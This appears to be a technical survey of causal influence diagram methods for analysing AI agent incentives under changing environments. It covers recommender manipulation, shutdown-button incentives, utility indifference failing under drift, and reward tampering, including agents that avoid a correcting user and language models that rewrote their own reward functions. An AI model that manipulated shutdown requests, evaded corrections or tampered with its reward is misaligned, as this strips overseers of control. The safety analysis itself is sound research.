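An agent can also gain from information that its designers did not give it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that the agent may infer an unobserved variable from the data it has. It may also find a way to observe the variable directly, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards.

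### Response incentives

A policy responds to X if, for some fixed values of the noise variables, setting X to some value changes the policy's decision. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A diagram admits a response incentive on X exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision.

Race admits a response incentive through the high school, but gender does not. Everitt and colleagues prove that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing the attribute would sometimes change the decision.

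The university can remove the response incentive on race by withholding the high school from the predictor. Race then admits value of information because no observation blocks its path to the grade. If someone later added race to the inputs, an optimal predictor could use it. In the original design, race admits a response incentive but no value of information.

### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

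X has value of control if the agent could do better by also choosing how X behaves:

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U_g].

Here π is the agent's policy and g is a new function for X that takes the same inputs as the old one. The diagram admits value of control on X exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node.

In the original recommender, all four variables other than the posts admit value of control. Changing the influenced opinions could raise clicks directly, and making the model of the user's opinions more accurate could help the recommender choose better posts. Even the user's original opinions qualify, though the posts cannot affect them. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) regard this as a shortcoming in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. For example, a chess program would always gain if its opponent resigned immediately, whether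 or not the program can cause this.

Instrumental control incentives cover only what the decision can affect. Suppose the recommender shows the post its policy selects, but the user's opinion is what it would have been after a different post d. Everything else, including the direct appeal of the post, stays as it was. Let U(X_d) denote the resulting utility, where X is the opinion. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and some set of observations o,

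E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

The 2021 definition leaves d unspecified, while the 2020 version explicitly requires that at least one alternative decision make a difference. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the idea with two imagined copies of the decision, one that influences the environment only through X and one that influences it in every other way. X has the incentive if the first copy affects utility.

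The test requires a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. In the original recommender, only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on such a path. Changing the utility to predicted clicks removes the influenced opinions from any such path.

### Side effects

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) extends the work of Everitt and colleagues by adding the impact incentive. An impact incentive on X exists if every optimal policy moves X more than a set distance from its value under some baseline policy. The diagram admits one if X and a utility node are both downstream of the decision, whether or not they lie on the same path.

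The repaired recommender therefore still admits an impact incentive on the user's opinions. Posts affect both opinions and predicted clicks, and the most persuasive posts may be the ones that users would have clicked on anyway, so the recommender may still persuade users even though it no longer gains by doing so.

Carey also gives an example in which the presence of an instrumental control incentive depends on what the analyst counts as the agent. A Q-learner chooses an action that affects the next state, which affects the reward. If the whole learner is the agent and the reward is its utility, the next state lies on a path from decision to utility. But one could also treat only the part that picks the highest entry in the Q-table as the agent, with that entry as its utility. The next state is then a side effect, and although the machine is the same, the instrumental control incentive disappears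 and only the impact incentive remains. A finding that an agent has no instrumental control incentive is therefore only as sound as the choice of decision and utility nodes.

### Why a missing path survives drift

Any result that holds for every parameterization also holds when the probabilities change over time. Everitt and colleagues' theorem on instrumental control incentives is such a result, so it covers a drifting environment, although they do not say so. Suppose the diagram of the repaired recommender includes every causal link that exists at any time during a year. Each week's functions and probabilities are then a parameterization of that diagram, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on opinions in any week.

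The argument holds even if the change is fast, large or unforeseeable. It also holds whether the change came from outside or from the recommender's earlier posts, provided the diagram includes the links through which those posts act.

The Q-learning theorem also covers every transition function on finitely many states and actions, but only for an endless run under one of them. It therefore does not cover a year in which the function changes every week. The incentive theorem applies to a single decision problem, so it can be applied separately to each of the year's 52 weekly problems. It also needs no limit on how much the function changes. In the regret bounds, the learner loses more reward when drift is faster, whereas here the effect through opinions is exactly zero at any rate of drift.

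A diagram of a single week can miss gains that arrive later. If the recommender maximises clicks over the whole year and its January posts affect March clicks by changing opinions, the analyst has to unroll the diagram over time. The original theorems cover only one decision, but Carey extends some of them to several by analysing one decision and treating the others as chance nodes. If the test then rules out a response, instrumental control or impact incentive, the agent has no such incentive at that decision, whatever policy it follows at the others.

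Whether an incentive exists can depend on those other decisions. In Carey's example, an agent can open a combination lock by choosing 9 twice. If it chooses 9 first, its second choice determines whether the lock opens, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit. If it chooses 8 first, the second digit makes no difference. A learner that keeps switching its first choice between 8 and 9 would therefore repeatedly gain and lose this incentive.

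The argument's most vulnerable assumption is that the diagram shows every link, and past data may not be enough to check this. Everitt and colleagues compare two models in which a variable W always copies the decision D. In the first, the utility is W + D. In the second, it is 2D, and W has no effect on it. The two models produce the same data under every policy, yet only the first has an instrumental control incentive on W. Telling them apart requires an intervention, such as holding W at 0 when D is 1, which gives a utility of 1 in the first model and 2 in the second.

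Changing the objective can also add a link. If the company rewards the time real users spend reading instead of predicted clicks, the influenced opinions affect the reward again, and the earlier conclusion no longer applies.

### An incentive that vanishes and reverses

A linear version of the original recommender shows what drift does when the path is present. Let D be 1 for a political post and 0 for an apolitical one, and suppose

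opinion = aD,

clicks = cD + b × opinion.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives clicks = (c + ab)D. The term c is the direct appeal of a political post, and ab is its effect through opinion. If the recommender shows the political post but the user's opinion stays as it would have been after the apolitical one, clicks are c instead of c + ab. The definition of an instrumental control incentive tests this difference, ab.

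With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the effect through opinion is 0.2 clicks. Suppose that after an election, strong opinions stop making people click, so b falls to 0, and that people with strong opinions later grow tired of the site, so b falls to −0.4. The results below use c = 0.1.

| b | Effect through opinion | Total effect of a political post | Best post | Effect through opinion after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
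| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Political | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Political | 0 |
| −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | Apolitical | 0 |

Although the arrows in the graph stay the same, the recommender first gains from hardening opinions, then neither gains nor loses from changing them, and finally gains from leaving them mild.

In the repaired design, predicted clicks are cD + b × original opinion. The influenced opinion does not appear in this formula, so it has no effect on predicted clicks for any values of a and b. The best post also no longer depends on b.

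The incentive is formally present again at b = −0.4, because the definition only requires the two expected utilities to differ. An "incentive" in these theorems therefore does not always mean that the agent benefits from the influence. If c were 0.3, for example, the political post would still be the better choice at b = −0.4, with a total effect of 0.1. The definition would count an instrumental control incentive even though the post's effect on opinions would reduce the recommender's clicks by 0.2.

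An analyst who measures an effect of 0.2 in January therefore knows little about the effect in June. The theorems do not help with this. To prove that a path from D through X to U admits an incentive, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and all other variables are zero. This shows that some parameterization has the incentive, but a real website may never come close to that parameterization.

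Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows it. He suggests that a proof might resemble the older result that variables which are not d-separated are dependent in almost all models. The linear example fits this suggestion, since ab is zero only if a or b is exactly zero. But an effect of 0.0001 also counts as present, so even a proof that incentives are almost always present would not show that they are large enough to matter in practice.

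### What each proof needs

The four tests rest on different assumptions. The proof for instrumental control incentives is the simplest. Suppose no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Then either the decision cannot affect X, so X_d(ε) = X(ε) for every setting ε of the noise, or X cannot affect the utility, so replacing X by X_d does not change the utility. In both cases, U(X_d) and U are equal for every ε, so their expected values are equal too.

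Everitt and colleagues prove this for an arbitrary policy, so it holds for badly trained agents as well as optimal ones. They define their models with independent noise variables, but this proof does not require independence. If two quantities agree for every value of the noise, they have the same average under any noise distribution, even if the noise variables are correlated. Everitt and colleagues do not mention this, but it matters when an unmodelled event changes several variables at once.

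The other three proofs rely on a lemma that some optimal policy uses only requisite observations. To prove it, Everitt and colleagues take any optimal policy and replace each nonrequisite observation it uses with a fixed value. Given the decision and the remaining observations, the discarded ones carry no information about the utility that the decision can affect, so the substitution doesn't lower expected utility. This step uses d-separation, which guarantees independence only if the noise variables are independent.

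For value of information, it follows that an agent can do equally well without X. For response incentives, the policy in the lemma does not respond to X, because no directed path from X to the decision remains. The proof for value of control applies the lemma after giving X a new function. X then has no path to the utility, so the new function does not benefit the agent.

| Concept | What the diagram must lack | Policies that the result covers | Independent noise |
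|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | An open path from X to a utility node that the decision affects | Compares the best policies with and without X | Needed |
| Response incentive | A directed path from X to the decision in the minimal reduction | At least one optimal policy | Needed, unless the full diagram also lacks the path |
| Value of control | A directed path from X to a utility node in the minimal reduction | Compares the best policies with and without control of X | Needed, unless the full diagram also lacks the path |
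| Instrumental control incentive | A directed path from the decision through X to a utility node | Every policy | Not needed |

The exceptions in the last column are not in the paper but follow from the proofs. If the full diagram has no directed path from X to the decision, no policy can respond to X, and the analyst does not need to discard any observations.

The grade predictor shows how correlated noise can make a test fail. Suppose that one year the university recruits women mainly through a mathematics competition. Half the applicants from one school are women. They average 74, while the men average 70. Gender still has no effect on grades, but the noise behind the two variables is now correlated. If the loss is squared error, the best prediction that ignores gender is 72 for all of them, which gives an average loss 4 higher than using gender would. Every optimal policy now responds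 to gender, which the test had ruled out. Everitt and colleagues warn that unanticipated correlations can give a predictor access to a sensitive attribute in roughly this way.

An analyst can repair the diagram by adding a node for whether an applicant came through the competition, with arrows to gender and grade. The test then correctly shows that a response incentive on gender is possible. The conclusion about instrumental control holds even without the new node. Predictions do not affect grades in this example, so the predictor cannot gain by changing grades, however the noise is correlated.

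Even when the noise is independent, the absence of a response incentive only means that some optimal policy does not respond. Suppose that in an ordinary year, predictions of 70 and 71 are equally accurate for one school. A predictor that gives the school's male applicants 70 and its female applicants 71 is optimal, and it responds to gender. There is still no response incentive, because a predictor that gives everyone 70 does just as well.

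A missing path in the full diagram provides a stronger guarantee. Once the university withholds the high school from the predictor, no directed path leads from race to the predicted grade, so no predictor, optimal or not, can respond to race. A predictor can still respond to gender, which remains among its inputs.

### The shutdown button

People who want a safe shutdown button usually want the AI system to have no reason to control the button, and to stop when someone presses it. The first requires that the system have no instrumental control incentive, and the second requires that it have a response incentive. A diagram can establish only the first for every parameterization.

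Carey describes a chatbot whose conversation is worth 1 to a user who values it and −1 to a user who does not, while stopping is worth 0. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user, which can affect whether the user asks it to stop. It then decides whether to obey.

Suppose the designers succeed in rewarding the chatbot for exactly what the conversation is worth to the user. If a fraction r of the users who press the button really want to stop, ignoring them is worth

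(1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r

on average. At r = 0.9 this is −0.8, so the best policy is to stop. Now suppose a new layout puts the button where people often hit it by accident, and r falls to 0.4. Ignoring the button is then worth 0.2. If the chatbot also does best to continue when nobody presses it, the best policy is never to stop. The response incentive has disappeared, though the button still sends the same signal and the diagram has the same arrows.

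Existing proposals have a similar weakness. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an assistant learns what a person values by observing their actions. Carey reports earlier findings that such an assistant may ignore instructions if the person is not rational enough or the assistant's initial beliefs are inaccurate.

Designers have more success removing the agent's reasons to control the button, though this depends on the method. Causal indifference, for example, calculates the agent's utility as if someone outside the system had set the instruction. This removes the path from manipulation through the user's request to the agent's utility, so the chatbot cannot gain anything by influencing the request, whether r is 0.9 or 0.4.

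An older method, utility indifference, gives the agent a compensating reward when someone asks it to shut down. The agent has no reason to control the shutdown button while this reward equals the value of continuing, but drift can make the two unequal. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent and the designers set the compensation at 10. If continuing later becomes worth 12, the agent gains 2 by preventing the request. If it falls to 8, the agent gains 2 by provoking one. Any fixed compensation has this problem. Carey describes the compensation as "finely tuned", though he does not discuss drift here. Designers could have the agent recalculate the compensation, but they would then depend on the accuracy of its estimates.

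Removing an agent's reason to control the button is also only a limited safeguard. Carey notes that causal indifference does not give the agent a reason to keep the human properly informed. An agent with utility indifference need not preserve equipment that it uses only during shutdown.

In Carey's analysis, three conditions together guarantee that the agent does not harm the human on average. The agent must be obedient, meaning that it shuts down whenever asked. It must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever stopping the agent has a higher expected utility than letting it continue. It must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down leaves the human with an expected utility of at least zero.

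Vigilance and caution both depend on expected utilities, which change with circumstances. If a user comes to rely on the chatbot for reminders to take medicine, shutting it down may become harmful, in which case the chatbot is no longer cautious. The theorem still holds after such changes, but someone has to recheck its conditions each time.

### Dense diagrams and weak links

A critic could object that the graphical tests rule out little in the real world, where almost everything affects almost everything else. Suppose the decision comes first, the utility comes last, and every variable has an arrow to all later ones. Then every variable in between lies on a path from decision to utility, so the test for instrumental control excludes none of them. The test for value of control is often even less informative. In the original recommender, it excludes none of the four variables other than the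 posts, while the test for instrumental control excludes two.

However, designers control some of the arrows. Everitt and colleagues point out that causal relationships often follow directly from the design of an agent and its objective. The recommender's designers cannot prevent posts from affecting opinions, but they can decide whether the reward depends on the affected opinions.

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues analysed a question-answering system that earns a reward for correct answers. If the system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and make the prediction come true. Its answers therefore affect the world, which affects its reward. In Stuart Armstrong's proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, a random draw decides whether people read each answer. The reward is zero if they read it, so the system can earn a reward only for correct answers that nobody reads.

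The state of the world can affect the reward only when nobody reads the answer, and in that case the answer does not affect the world. There is therefore no path from the answer through the world to the reward, even if the node for the state of the world contains the entire economy, with any number of links inside it, and markets react differently every day.

Weak links are harder to deal with because an arrow stands for any effect, large or small. Drawing every possible link produces a dense diagram, but whether the weak ones can be left out depends on their size. In the linear example, suppose b is at most 1, and the analyst omits the arrow from posts to opinions because a is at most 0.01 in size. The neglected effect is then at most 0.01 clicks. If a later drifts to 0.3, the limit rises to 0.3 clicks. Omitting a weak link therefore requires an assumption about how far the dynamics can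 move, much as the ε-MDP bounds for Q-learning do.

The diagrams also cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. If two designs both keep the path through opinions, an effect of 0.2 looks the same as an effect of 0.002. Ordinary data is not enough to estimate the difference, because the definition combines the direct appeal of one post with the opinion that a different post would have produced, and nobody can observe a user in both situations. Carey concludes that measuring an incentive's strength requires either further independence assumptions or definitions that are easier to test. In a drifting environment, the estimate would also go out of date.

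Carey considers the tests most useful when experts know which variables affect which but do not know the exact relationships. With abundant experimental data, they could calculate properties such as counterfactual fairness directly and would not need the diagram. Drift makes such partial knowledge more common. For example, a company may have measured exactly how its posts affected opinions and clicks last year. If those relationships have since changed, the measurements are out of date, but the company's engineers still know whether influenced opinions enter into the reward.

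## When the agent must learn changing dynamics from past observations

The graphical tests apply to an agent that chooses the best policy for a model with known probabilities. Real agents usually must learn the probabilities from experience, and old experience helps only if it is informative about the present. A diagram can include this learning by treating the unknown probabilities as a hidden variable. The tests' results about information then depend on how the analyst represents that variable over time.

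### One hidden parameter for every step

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues draw a three-step MDP whose transition function the agent does not know. They add a chance node Θᵀ for the unknown transition parameters, with a probability distribution over their possible values. Arrows run from Θᵀ to S₂ and S₃, but no information link runs from Θᵀ to either action, because the agent cannot observe the parameters. The second action, A₂, has information links from the current state S₂ and from earlier states, actions and rewards, which carry information about the hidden parameters.

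D-separation explains why the extra links matter. If the agent knows the transition function, S₂ blocks every path from S₁ to the final reward R₃, and remembering S₁ is useless. The hidden parameter adds another path:

S₁ → S₂ ← Θᵀ → S₃ → R₃.

S₂ is a collider on this path, and the agent observes it, so the path is open. A robot can learn how slippery the floor is from ending up against a wall, but only if it remembers where it started and which way it tried to go.

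The single node Θᵀ represents stationarity only if both transitions use the same parameters in the same way, as they do when one unknown function T(s′ | s, a; Θᵀ) governs every step. Evidence about the first step is then also evidence about the second. The arrows alone do not guarantee this, because Θᵀ could contain separate, unrelated parameters for S₂ and S₃.

### A separate parameter for each step

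To let the dynamics change, one can replace Θᵀ with two nodes, Θ₁ for the transition to S₂ and Θ₂ for the transition to S₃. If the parameters change gradually, an arrow runs from Θ₁ to Θ₂, and longer problems have a chain of such arrows. The path from the old state to the final reward becomes

S₁ → S₂ ← Θ₁ → Θ₂ → S₃ → R₃.

The path is still open, so remembering S₁ can still be useful. If nature instead draws a new parameter independently at every step, the arrow from Θ₁ to Θ₂ disappears and the path ends at Θ₁. S₁ then has no value of information under any parameterization. The agent needs only the current state, as it would if it knew the dynamics perfectly, but here because past observations carry no information about the current parameter.

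An analyst who does not know how the parameters are related should draw the chain. It covers both a fixed environment, where Θ₂ equals Θ₁, and independent draws, where Θ₂ does not depend on Θ₁, so a proof that the chain admits no incentive holds in both cases. Leaving out the arrow from Θ₁ to Θ₂ is as strong an assumption as stationarity, though it may look more cautious.

S₁ admits a response incentive even when the parameters are independent, because S₁ affects S₂ and the best action can depend on S₂. Problems without a changing state make it easier to see which responses come from learning.

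### A regime that drives two mechanisms

A regime variable represents which set of dynamics currently applies. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action with a payoff of 0 and a risky action with a payoff of 10 in one regime and −10 in the other. The regimes are equally likely, and the agent cannot see which one it is in. Before choosing, it receives a signal that matches the regime 90 per cent of the time. The regime has arrows to both the signal and the payoff because it affects both of their mechanisms.

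Without the signal, the risky action is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0,

which is no better than the safe action. After a favourable signal it is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8.

After an unfavourable signal the risky action is worth −8, so the agent takes the safe action and gets 0. Each signal arrives half the time, so the agent averages 4, which is the signal's value of information. If the signal and the payoff shared no regime variable, the risky action would be worth 0 after either signal, and the signal's value of information would also be 0.

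Suppose the regime exists but the analyst leaves it out of the diagram. The diagram then has no open path from the signal to the payoff once the decision is known. The signal therefore fails the test for value of information, even though the agent gains 4 by using it. The hidden regime correlates the noise behind the signal with the noise behind the payoff, as the mathematics competition did for gender and grades.

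The test for response incentives also fails, because every optimal policy follows the signal. Adding the regime to the diagram corrects both errors, because it adds the open path signal ← regime → payoff.

Data from a stable period would not reveal the mistake. While the good regime lasts, the risky action yields a reward of 10 every day whatever the signal, so the signal and the reward are uncorrelated. An analyst could reasonably conclude that they have no common cause. The correlation appears only in records that include both regimes.

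An election campaign could be such a regime for a recommender. It makes political posts more persuasive and leads people to search for political news. The searches help the recommender predict how persuasive its posts will be, even if searching doesn't change anyone's opinions.

The unknown-MDP diagram contains a similar assumption, that Θᵀ has no common cause with Θᴿ, a separate hidden node for the reward function's parameters. If the agent observes the states, past transitions provide no evidence about Θᴿ. When one event changes both the dynamics and the rewards, the two nodes need a common parent, and arguments about reward tampering that treat the reward function as independent of the dynamics also need checking.

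### How quickly old observations lose their value

Regimes can also persist from one day to the next. Suppose that every evening the agent learns the risky action's payoff for that day, even if it played safe, and that this payoff reveals the day's regime. If the regime switches overnight with probability 0.1, yesterday's payoff correctly indicates today's regime 90 per cent of the time. Knowing yesterday's payoff is therefore worth 4, the same as the signal.

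More generally, let q be the probability of a switch each night. If the agent's latest information is k days old, that information is worth

5 |1 − 2q|ᵏ.

At q = 0.1, the value of past observations falls from 4 after one day to 3.2 after two and about 0.54 after ten. At q = 0, the regime never changes, so past observations keep their full value of 5. At q = 0.5, each day's regime is independent of the previous day's, so past observations have no value.

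At q = 0.9, observing yesterday's payoff is again worth 4. The regime now changes almost every night, but the agent can profit by expecting the change. The value of past observations depends on how predictable the changes are, not on how rare they are. The arrow between Θ₁ and Θ₂ represents this predictability and is compatible with both slow and fast change.

The three ways of drawing the parameters also differ in what a policy can respond to:

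| How the regime behaves | Value of yesterday's payoff | Further value of knowing today's regime | Response incentive on yesterday's regime | Response incentive on today's regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regime for all days | 5 | 0 | Yes | Yes, as it is the same variable |
| Chain with a 10 per cent chance of switching | 4 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Independent each day | 0 | 5 | No | No |

In the chain, yesterday's regime affects yesterday's payoff, which the agent observes before choosing. Today's regime affects only today's payoff, which comes after the choice. If someone changed today's regime and left everything before it alone, no policy could respond to the change. Today's regime still has value of information, since knowing it would help the agent choose, even though the agent cannot observe it.

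The chain also limits how much an agent can gain from more data. Once the agent knows yesterday's regime, older records don't help it predict today's. With a 10 per cent chance of switching, an agent with a thousand years of data still earns an average of 4 a day, 1 less than an agent that sees the current regime.

Past observations can also give an agent a reason to experiment. Suppose it sees the risky action's payoff only on days when it takes that action. In a two-day problem with q = 0.1, taking the risk on the first day gains nothing on average that day, but it raises the expected payoff on the second day from 0 to 4. The agent would accept an average loss of up to 4 on the first day for this information, but no loss if the regimes were independent. Everitt and colleagues state the general principle that if an observation can affect reward only through the agent's own later actions,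 the only instrumental reason to influence it is to make it more informative about something else. A recommender could have such a reason to try out manipulative posts, to find out how persuadable its users are. This depends on whether persuadability persists long enough for the answer to be useful.

In all these cases, the agent's actions do not affect how the dynamics change. If the agent's first action does affect Θ₂, a directed path runs from the action through the dynamics to the reward, and the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the dynamics.

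### Would the policy adapt?

Ordinary influence diagrams leave the choice of policy outside the graph. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) includes it by giving every variable an extra parent, called its mechanism. The mechanism of a chance or utility node contains the parameters of its probability distribution, and the mechanism of a decision contains the agent's decision rule. In the resulting mechanised graph, an arrow from the mechanism of X to a decision rule means that some change in that mechanism would lead the agent to choose a different rule.

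Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right and ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75, because ice sometimes makes it slip the other way. Cheese lies in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. Going right finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

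If the probability that the cheese is on the right falls to 0.1, a mouse that keeps going right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time. A mouse that knows about the change goes left and again succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism for the cheese to the mouse's decision rule. As with admitted incentives, the arrow does not mean that every change matters. If the probability falls only to 0.6, for example, going right is still best.

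Hammond and colleagues distinguish pre-policy interventions, which agents know about when they choose their policies, from post-policy interventions, which happen too late for agents to adapt to. The mouse that goes left faces a pre-policy intervention, and the one that keeps going right faces a post-policy one. An unannounced change in the world resembles a post-policy intervention at first and a pre-policy intervention once the agent has learned about it. Neither category describes the period in between, when the agent is still learning, and this may be most of the time if the world keeps changing.

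The distinction matters more when several agents adapt to one another. Hammond and colleagues describe a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and a firm that can see only whether the worker went to university. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and a degree costs 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if lazy. In one equilibrium, every worker gets a degree and the firm hires only graduates. Suppose a lottery instead sends half of all workers to university. If the firm knows this, it hires everyone, because a degree no longer carries information about the worker, and the average worker gets 4.25. If the firm does not know and still rejects everyone without a degree, the average worker gets only 1.75 under the same payoffs.

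Mechanised graphs show whether an informed agent would adapt, but not how it becomes informed. Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows the parameters of the game, and they leave relaxing this assumption to others. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse could learn from repeated trials. The experimenter changes a mechanism at every time step and observes the decision rule after learning has converged, which would strictly take infinitely many games. Under this procedure, the graph's arrows depend on a convergence result. If the cheese moves again before the mouse has caught up, the mouse may never show the adaptation that the graph predicts.

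Kenton and colleagues also rely on stationarity when they compress a repeated problem into a single graph. They start with two rounds of a bandit problem. The first round's reward mechanism affects the reward the agent receives, which affects its policy in the second round. They then merge the two rounds' reward mechanisms into one node, so an intervention on that node changes both rounds in the same way. The merged graph has an arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy. In the unmerged graph, this arrow starts at the first round's mechanism, as in the chain of regimes, where the agent can respond to yesterday's dynamics but not today's.

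Whether a system adapts also depends on what the analyst includes in it. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. By this definition, a policy frozen after training is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. If a company retrains its recommender every month, the company and recommender together may adapt to drift even though no single version does.

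### Mechanisms that depend on each other

Kenton and colleagues also apply mechanised graphs to the repaired recommender, which earns reward for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. They ask where the click model comes from. If engineers fit it to past data, then a change in how posts influence users also changes the fitted model, and so changes the recommender's policy. The mechanised graph contains the path

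how posts influence opinions → how the model predicts clicks → the recommender's policy,

although the ordinary diagram has no path from influenced opinions to predicted clicks.

The linear recommender shows how this can happen. Suppose a political post's direct appeal earns it 0.1 fewer clicks than an apolitical post, but it gains 0.2 clicks by changing the user's opinion. A model of direct appeal alone predicts a difference of −0.1, and the recommender shows apolitical posts. A model fitted to past clicks predicts the total difference, 0.1, and the recommender shows political posts. If users later became impossible to persuade, the refitted model would predict −0.1 and the recommender would switch back to apolitical posts. The recommender is therefore adapting to how its posts influence people.

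The theorem on instrumental control incentives still holds within a single month. Changing this user's opinion doesn't raise this month's predicted clicks, because the fitted model is already fixed. But this recommender does choose posts for their effect on opinions, which its designers wanted to avoid. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is trustworthy only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has an incoming arrow. They think Everitt and colleagues probably had a different kind of click model in mind, but the original diagram looks the same for both kinds.

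This condition is a serious restriction when the environment changes. It rules out a click model that engineers keep updating with user data, which is an obvious way to deal with drift. A fixed model satisfies the condition more easily, but its predictions become less accurate as users' tastes change.

Omitting the regime can also make a mechanised graph wrong. In the signal example, suppose the signal's accuracy falls from 90 to 10 per cent. An agent that knows this does the opposite of what the signal suggests and still earns 4 on average, while an agent that does not know loses 4. The decision rule therefore depends on the signal's mechanism. But the graphical rule for drawing arrows between mechanisms uses d-separation, which shows no connection between the signal's mechanism and the payoff when the regime is missing. The graph therefore has no arrow from the signal's mechanism to the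 decision rule.

### Which measurements still hold?

An engineer who measured last year's users may want to know which results are still usable. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study this question for experimental results from one population that researchers want to apply to another. Their selection diagrams add a selection node to the causal diagram that both populations share, with an arrow from that node to each variable whose mechanism might differ. A variable without such an arrow is assumed to have the same function and noise distribution in both populations.

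One of their examples compares the same place at two times. A trial finds that a patient's cholesterol level is a good predictor of a drug's effect on heart disease. Manufacturers then start selling other products that lower cholesterol, which changes how cholesterol depends on the drug. If nothing else has changed, researchers can keep the trial's results for each cholesterol level and update only the weights:

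P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | x).

Here x is the treatment, z is the cholesterol level and y is the disease. The sum runs over all levels of z, the asterisk marks probabilities at the later time, and do(x) means that researchers assign the treatment themselves.

The same formula works for the three-node recommender, where political posts make opinions strong with probability p. Suppose p falls from 0.4 to 0.1 after an election, while the click probabilities for strong and mild opinions stay the same. The selection diagram then needs only one selection node, pointing to opinions. Engineers can measure the new p and put it into the old expression for expected clicks, 0.4 + 0.5p, without measuring clicks again. This fails if a hidden factor affects both opinions and either posts or clicks. If every variable needs a selection node, last year's experiments don't help.

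A selection node resembles a regime variable. According to *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), selection diagrams represent differences between populations as unobserved factors that could cause them. But the analyst using a selection diagram knows which population each dataset comes from, whereas the agent in the signal example doesn't know which regime it is in.

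In that example, both the signal and the payoff differ between regimes, so the selection diagram has a selection node for each. An analyst who knows the regime does not need the signal. Pearl and Bareinboim note that their analysis uses only the locations of the selection nodes, so it does not distinguish between mechanisms that change together and mechanisms that change separately. But for an agent that cannot see the regime, the signal is worth 4 if the two mechanisms change together and 0 if they change separately.

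Selection diagrams can therefore show an engineer which parts of an old model to measure again, but not what an agent will learn or what it has an incentive to influence. They also handle only some changes in the arrows. Pearl and Bareinboim explain how to include a causal link that exists only in the new population, but leave aside links that have disappeared or reversed direction.

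## Tampering with a reward function that changes over time

Designers sometimes change an agent's reward function after deployment to fix a mistake or respond to new circumstances. An agent that maximises reward might gain by preventing the change or by rewriting the reward function itself. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to look for designs that give the agent no reason to do either. Their model allows the reward function to change at every step. If the rest of the environment changes too, whether their conclusions still hold depends largely on whether the two changes have a common cause.

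### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

The model separates the implemented reward function, which the system actually computes, from the intended one, which its designers want it to optimise. Θᴿₜ stands for the parameters of the implemented function at step t, and Θᴿ\* for those of the intended function. In state Sₜ the agent receives R(Sₜ; Θᴿₜ), but the designers care about R(Sₜ; Θᴿ\*). The implemented parameters change from one step to the next with probabilities

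P(Θᴿₜ₊₁ | Θᴿₜ, Θᴿ\*, Sₜ, Aₜ).

This expression covers both the user's corrections and the agent's interference. To tell them apart, the designers list the conditions under which they expect the implemented reward function to eventually match the intended one. The agent tampers if it influences the implemented function by breaking one of these conditions.

In the example, an agent walks around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

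Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers intend +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with a reward function that wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both of the function's parameters. Two other tiles each flip the sign of one parameter whenever the agent stands on them. The designers require that the agent not walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles.

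An optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. One rock and one diamond then earn it 2 per step, although their intended value is 0. This illustrates the paper's Claim 1, that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. An instrumental goal here is something the agent can bring about that raises its reward.

There is some evidence of such behaviour in language models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. In held-out environments, some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. They did so in less than 1 per cent of cases, and further training did not eliminate the behaviour. The review cautions that such a training sequence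 may not arise naturally.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy that Everitt and colleagues call current-RF (reward function) optimization. At step k, the agent evaluates all future states with its current reward function, so it maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θᴿₖ) over later steps t. Changing the reward function then doesn't directly raise this sum.

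Such an agent may push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of reversal time-inconsistency (TI) and consider two kinds of agent. A TI-considering agent predicts what it will do under later reward functions. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would keep optimising today's function and never observe a later one.

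As an invented example, suppose the agent currently gets +1 for a rock in the goal area and −1 for a diamond. The short route passes the user and would leave eight steps to collect reward, while a detour around the user would leave six.

- The TI-considering agent predicts that after meeting the user it will deliver a diamond, which today's function values at −8. The detour is worth 6, so it avoids the user.
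- The TI-ignoring agent expects to deliver a rock either way. It compares 8 with 6 and takes the short route. The user corrects the reward function, and the agent delivers a diamond.

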